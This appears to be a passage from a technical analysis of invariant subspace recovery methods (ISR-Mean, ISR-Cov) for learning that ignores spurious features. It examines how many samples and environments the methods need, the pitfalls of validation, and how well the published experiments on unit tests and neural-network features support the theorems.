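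The noise follows from the same theory of random matrices. The singular values of an n × d Gaussian data matrix lie roughly between √n − √d and √n + √d. Squaring and dividing by n shows that the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance stray from 1 by about 2√(d/n). Subtracting two independent estimates multiplies the noise by √2, which gives

‖noise‖ ≈ 2√(2d/n) = 2√(20/5000) ≈ 0.13.

This is more than twice the signal, so the five eigenvalues nearest zero need not belong to the invariant directions. Setting the noise equal to the signal gives

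n ≈ 8d / (difference in variance)² = 80 / 0.0025 = 32,000.

This is again an order-of-magnitude figure for when recovery starts to become possible, not for when it becomes accurate. With 32,000 examples, the spurious part of a kept direction is typically still about 0.35 times as large as its invariant part. Reducing that ratio to 0.1 takes about 400,000 examples.

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small differences require many more examples. A difference of 0.01 raises the 32,000 to 800,000, while a difference of 0.5 lowers it to a few hundred. The requirement also grows with the number of coordinates. Wang and colleagues report that ResNet-50, one of the networks they use, has 2,048-dimensional features. At that dimension, a difference of 0.05 would require about 6.5 million examples per environment. Reducing the dimension first, as they do, lowers the requirement,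 provided the reduction preserves the invariant features.

The flag-mean version of ISR-Cov uses more of the data than the single-pair version, but the pairs it combines are not independent. Ten environments form 45 pairs but supply only ten independent covariance estimates, so an error in one estimate affects nine pairs. If the spurious variances differ little across environments, every pair gives a weak signal.

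A simpler improvement is to use the negative class as well, since ignoring it leaves half the examples unused when the classes are balanced. In the original model, averaging the two classes' covariance estimates reduces the noise by a factor of √2. ISR-Mean can gain in the same way by reversing the sign of the negative-class mean and averaging it with the positive-class mean. Both improvements depend on symmetry between the classes, which real data may lack.

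### Choosing the number of spurious dimensions

Both algorithms require d_c, or equivalently d_s, but for real data we know neither. An obvious way to estimate d_c is to sort the eigenvalues and look for a jump between the small ones, which we attribute to noise, and the large ones.

This works well in the large example with 2,000 environments, where the spurious eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9 and the invariant one is near 0.0002. With 1,001 environments, the spurious eigenvalues spread from about 4 almost down to zero without a clear break. The only sharp drop is to the eigenvalue that is exactly zero. When E ≤ d, that drop always comes after E − 1 eigenvalues, so using it to estimate d_s gives E − 1 regardless of the true value.

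Comparing the eigenvalues with the noise level is safer. The variance of an estimated class mean along any direction is the within-class variance in that direction divided by n, so the learner can estimate it. We can then discard a direction only if the class means vary along it clearly more than noise would explain. Wang and colleagues state their 2023 appendix rule without a threshold, and this test supplies one. It prevents noise from causing us to discard invariant features, but it cannot detect a spurious feature whose signal is below the noise.

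The other approach, validation, is to try several values of d_s and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. If the held-out data come from the training environments, the choice is biased towards values of d_s that are too small.

The reason is that each increase in d_s takes a feature away from the classifier. With unlimited data, this can never lower the smallest achievable loss, and removing a spurious feature often raises it in the training environments. The running example shows the effect for ISR-Mean with exact means and equal amounts of data from all three environments:

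| Assumed d_s | Features kept | Average accuracy on held-out training data | Accuracy at spurious mean (−2, −2), variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 88% | about 44% |
| 1 | z_c and z_e1 + z_e2 | 88% | about 44% |
| 2 (correct) | z_c | 84% | 84% |

Validation selects an incorrect value, and more held-out data from the same environments would make this error more certain. With little training data, removing features can also reduce overfitting, which may hide this bias or reverse it.

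Holding out a whole environment is a better test. If ISR-Cov learns from environments 1 and 2 and we validate on environment 3, the classifier that uses only z_c scores 84.1%. The classifier that uses z_c + 0.39(z_e1 + z_e2), which did better in both training environments, falls to 80.9%. However, the held-out environment can't be used for training, and ISR-Mean needs all three here. Holding one out also helps only if the spurious features relate to the label differently there than in training. If the relation is similar, classifiers that use those features will still do better in the held-out environment.

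## What the experiments show

In simulations that meet a method's assumptions, ISR succeeds with about as many environments as the theorems predict. Some of the other favourable results have different causes, and one has no explanation. The tests on neural-network features show useful gains in accuracy, but the theory does not cover these tests.

### The Linear Unit-Tests

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) proposed three small problems, each with a rotated version. Wang and colleagues use the two classification problems, Examples 2 and 3, and their rotated versions, 2s and 3s. Each problem has five invariant and five spurious features, with 10,000 examples per environment and 2 to 10 environments. The observed coordinates in Examples 2 and 3 are the latent features themselves, while in 2s and 3s a random rotation mixes those features.

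The rotation makes a problem harder for methods that treat each coordinate separately. In theory it does not affect ISR, because the eigenvectors rotate with the data.

Each reported error is an average over 50 random seeds. Before testing, the experimenters shuffle the spurious features among the examples of each environment, which breaks their link to the label. The oracle is ERM trained on data shuffled in the same way. This test is fairly mild, because a classifier that uses only spurious features is still right about half the time, whereas reversing the correlation would make it wrong almost every time.

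The comparison methods are ERM, IRMv1 and inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA), which penalizes differences between environments in the gradient of the loss. With three environments, Aubin and colleagues found these average test errors:

| Problem | ERM | IGA | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 42% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 2s | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 3 | 48% | 47% | 49% | 0% |
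| Example 3s | 48% | 48% | 49% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues took the baseline results on these four problems from the earlier paper instead of rerunning them. The comparison favours ISR in two ways. First, ISR uses the true number of invariant features, which the other methods are not given. Second, the other methods have settings to tune, such as the penalty weight in IRMv1, and the experimenters chose these by validation on unshuffled data from the training environments. As explained earlier, that kind of validation rewards the use of spurious features.

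Wang and colleagues leave out Example 1, which is a regression problem. All its features have mean zero in every environment, so ISR-Regression would have no differences between means to use. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020), which tests IGA on the same four classification problems, also omits Example 1, because the label's distribution given the invariant features changes between environments.

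### Example 3 and the threshold for ISR-Mean

Example 3 follows the Gaussian model closely. The two classes are equally common, and the invariant features have mean 0.1 in each coordinate for one class and −0.1 for the other. Each environment draws its spurious mean from N(0, I). Every feature has a within-class standard deviation of 0.1, so the optimal invariant predictor makes mistakes on about 1.3% of examples. (The notation of Aubin and colleagues makes 0.1 the variance, but the error would then be 24%, far above the oracle's reported error.)

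Random spurious means affinely span the five dimensions with probability one once there are six environments. Wang and colleagues report that ISR-Mean matches the oracle when E > 5, as Theorem 1 predicts. This is good evidence for the theorem, since the problem satisfies its assumptions and nothing else in the data indicates which features are invariant. Because the spurious variances are equal, no method could be guaranteed to succeed with fewer environments.

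Aubin and colleagues say that IRMv1 approaches optimality on this problem at about d_s + 1 environments, while Wang and colleagues say that IRM needs more environments than ISR to match the oracle. Both can be true, because approaching the oracle is easier than matching it. The results therefore show a smaller advantage for ISR over IRMv1 near the threshold than Wang and colleagues' description suggests.

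ERM's lag is easier to explain. ERM can reach a low training error with spurious features even when there are several more environments than ISR-Mean needs to remove them. Wendel's theorem gives the probability that random points all lie on one side of some plane through the origin. It implies that with six environments, there is a 31/32 chance that some linear classifier using only spurious features puts every class mean on the correct side. With ten environments, the chance is still 1/2.

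### An unexplained result for ISR-Cov

Wang and colleagues report that ISR-Cov also matches the oracle on Examples 3 and 3s when E > 5, even though it should not, because the spurious variance is the same in every environment.

The invariant and spurious features have the same variance, 0.01, and the mixing map is either the identity or a rotation, so the class covariance is 0.01·I in every environment. Two estimated covariances therefore differ only by sampling noise. This noise has no preferred direction, so ISR-Cov should keep a random five-dimensional subspace. Averaging over more pairs of environments would not help, because the average of random subspaces is also random.

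With probability one, a random five-dimensional subspace of a ten-dimensional space contains no purely invariant direction. Every kept feature would then include a spurious part, and because the spurious means are typically about ten times as long as the invariant mean, ISR-Cov's error should be well above the oracle's.

The paper acknowledges that these two problems violate ISR-Cov's assumption but does not explain the result. Its summary of the evidence for Theorem 2 lists only the other problems. A covariance computed over both classes together, or around zero instead of the class mean, would contain information about the class means and might help. The published algorithm uses neither, so the result remains unexplained.

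To test ISR-Cov properly, Wang and colleagues created Example 3′ and a rotated version, 3s′. In both, they drew each environment's spurious standard deviation uniformly from 0.1 to 0.3 and left everything else unchanged. On these examples, ISR-Cov matches the oracle with as few as two environments, while the other methods perform much as they did on Example 3.

This supports Theorem 2 in the single-variance case it was written for. With two environments, the match with the oracle is probably approximate. Two random standard deviations fall within 0.01 of each other about one time in ten, and the difference in variance is then about as small as the sampling noise, so a few of the 50 runs should do worse than the oracle.

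### Why Example 2 is a weak test

Example 2 imitates the problem of cows and camels. The animal sets the five invariant features to about +1 or −1, and the background does the same for the five spurious features. The background matches the animal with probability p, which is 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 in the first three environments and between 0.9 and 1 in any others. The invariant features then shrink to a fiftieth of their size. (Aubin and colleagues give a scale of 0.01 for them, but Wang and colleagues give 0.02.)

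Both ISR methods reach the oracle's performance with a small number of environments, and the other methods do far worse. However, the data do not satisfy the conditions of either theorem.

Within the positive class, we can write the spurious features as

z_e = g·**1** + noise,

where **1** is the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and g is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The noise has the same variance v in every direction. The class mean and covariance are therefore

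(2p − 1)·**1** and vI + 4p(1 − p)·**11**ᵀ.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that background matches animal, p | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Class mean of each spurious feature, 2p − 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Covariance between any two spurious features, 4p(1 − p) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Share of cows | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Test error of a classifier that uses only the background | 43% | 50% | 42% |
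| Test error of IRMv1 with three environments | 43% | 50% | 42% |

Only p changes in these formulas, so the mean and covariance change only along a single direction, **1**, of the five-dimensional spurious space. ISR-Mean's condition, ISR-Cov's condition and the joint condition therefore all fail, however many environments we add. Theorem 2 needs the covariances to differ in every spurious direction, so Example 2 doesn't satisfy ISR-Cov's assumption, although Wang and colleagues count it among the datasets that do.

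The methods can still succeed because the four unchanging directions, which are perpendicular to **1**, carry no information about the label. In those directions, the spurious features are noise with mean zero and the same variance in both classes. All the spurious information lies along **1**, and two environments are enough to identify that direction. Example 2 therefore has effectively one spurious dimension, so success with few environments does not show that ISR can remove five such dimensions.

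The small scale of the invariant features also helps. After setting aside **1**, nine directions remain along which the exact class means and covariances are constant, and both algorithms have to choose five of them. The theorems don't determine which five, so with finite data the choice depends on sampling noise. At a scale of 0.02, the estimated means of the invariant features fluctuate 50 times less than those of the harmless spurious features, and their estimated variances fluctuate 2,500 times less, so the invariant features look the most stable.

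ISR-Cov can produce this ranking from two environments. ISR-Mean needs six to rank all five spurious directions above the invariant ones, because with fewer environments some directions tie exactly. If the invariant features had a somewhat larger scale than the background, the same rule would tend to discard four of their five dimensions and keep the harmless noise instead.

The baselines also do poorly because the invariant features are small. These features determine the label almost perfectly, and the training data include some cows on sand and camels on grass, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training distribution would also make none after shuffling. ERM could find such a classifier even with one environment, given unlimited data and perfect optimization. In practice, as Aubin and colleagues point out, such small features need very large weights, which are hard to reach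 with gradient descent and most forms of regularization.

In the last two rows of the table, IRMv1 performed as a background-only classifier would, to the nearest percentage point. ISR avoids this outcome by removing the background direction before it fits the classifier. This is a practical advantage, but we can't infer from it how many environments each method needs.

### More classes and numerical labels

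The multiclass test is closer to the theory. Wang and colleagues vary the number of classes k from 2 to 7, again with five invariant and five spurious features. Each class has its own random spurious mean in each environment, and the invariant features have one-tenth the scale of the spurious ones.

With k classes, ISR-Multiclass reaches the oracle's error at roughly ⌈5/k⌉ + 1 environments, which is about three environments for three classes and two for more than five. ISR-Mean, which uses only one of the classes, and ERM have higher errors when there are more than five classes and fewer than five environments. These results support the claim that additional classes can replace environments, at least when the class means move independently.

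The test could expose the algorithm's weakness with surplus eigenvectors only when there are many environments. With two classes and nine environments, the algorithm takes eight eigenvectors from each class, although there are only five spurious directions. The other three come from noise in the invariant features. Two three-dimensional subspaces of a five-dimensional space always share a direction, so the algorithm would mark the same invariant direction for removal in both classes.

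For regression, Wang and colleagues keep five invariant features and vary d_s from 3 to 6. Consistent with its theorem, ISR-Regression roughly matches the oracle with d_s + 1 or more environments, apart from the difficulty at exactly d_s + 1 described earlier. The case d_s = 6 violates the paper's assumption that d_s is at most d_c, but they note that their method does not need it.

ISR-Regression also has a lower error than ERM and IRMv1 when there are fewer than d_s environments. IRMv1 does worse than ERM. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) similarly reports that IRMv1 can generalize worse than ERM, that it has problems with scaling, and that small changes to the optimal regressor can make it unstable. The large scale of the spurious features makes the regression test particularly unfavourable to IRMv1, so the result is weak evidence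 about the ideal IRM objective.

### Features from neural networks

Wang and colleagues also apply ISR to the internal features of trained networks. They use three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute predicts the label during training:

- **Waterbirds:** the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
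- **CelebA:** the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the spurious attribute. The smallest group is blond men.
- **MultiNLI:** the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. Negation words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.

Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, and the main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. The experimenters train a network, extract its features, and use ISR to replace the final linear classifier. They compare networks trained with ERM, reweighting, and GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over ten runs.

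| Dataset and training method | Original classifier | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA, ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA, reweighting | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
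| MultiNLI, reweighting | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| MultiNLI, GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

The gains are largest after ERM, the only one of the three methods whose training loss doesn't use group labels. The paper says that ISR improves worst-group accuracy in every case, but ISR-Mean slightly lowers it after GroupDRO on Waterbirds. That drop is smaller than the variation between runs, as are several of the gains after GroupDRO. ISR can also lower average accuracy. On CelebA after ERM, ISR-Cov reduces it from 95.1% to 90.1%.

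ISR does not need an environment label for every image. With labels for a random 10% of the Waterbirds training set, ISR-Mean still raised the worst-group accuracy of the ERM networks to 73.4%. ISR-Cov reached 80.9% with labels for half the images.

Whether ISR-Mean or ISR-Cov performs better depends on the features. Wang and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised it to 71.8%, and ISR-Cov raised it to 55.8%.

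None of these results tests the theorems, because the environments differ from those in the Gaussian model. In the model, spurious features can help predict the label within an environment. In these experiments, the spurious attribute defines the environments, so one Waterbirds environment contains all the water backgrounds and the other all the land backgrounds. The type of background is constant within each environment, so it can help predict the bird only in the pooled data, where waterbirds are more common in one environment than in the other.

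ISR-Mean compares, for example, the average landbird on water with the average landbird on land, and suppresses the difference. This is a reasonable way to erase a known attribute. However, the test images come from the same two environments in different proportions, so the experiment does not measure performance in a new environment.

With only two environments, ISR-Mean has to use d_s = 1, while the experimenters tune d_s for ISR-Cov. Nobody knows which directions in these features are invariant, so we cannot check whether either method recovered the right subspace.

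To avoid numerical problems, the experimenters also depart from the published algorithms by shrinking the features along the spurious directions instead of removing them. They call the two equivalent, which is true only if the features shrink to zero. An unregularized logistic regression can undo partial shrinking by increasing its weights. Partial shrinking therefore has an effect only if the regression is regularized or not fully trained, or if the experimenters keep the original classifier's weights, which they say sometimes works well.

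The 2023 paper adds tests of the other two variants on network features. In a ten-class task where each digit usually has its own colour, ISR-Multiclass raised the average accuracy of ERM networks from 58.2% to 78.5%, compared with 99.0% for an oracle. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 0% to 21.9%. ISR-Regression made smaller improvements. When predicting the rotation of clothing images, it reduced ERM's average error from 0.262 to 0.247, while the oracle's error was 0.112. For law students' grades, it raised the share of variance that the ERM network explained from 22.4% to 23.9%, compared with 32.1% for the oracle.

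Simpler ways of using the same group labels can match or beat ISR. On CLIP's features, reweighting the groups raised the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 53.0% to 82.5%, while ISR-Mean without reweighting reached 71.8%. Adding ISR-Mean to reweighting raised accuracy further, to 85.1%. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson that retraining only the last layer on balanced data can match or beat GroupDRO. Their tables do not include that comparison for the networks trained with ERM, so we cannot tell how much of the gain on those networks requires ISR.
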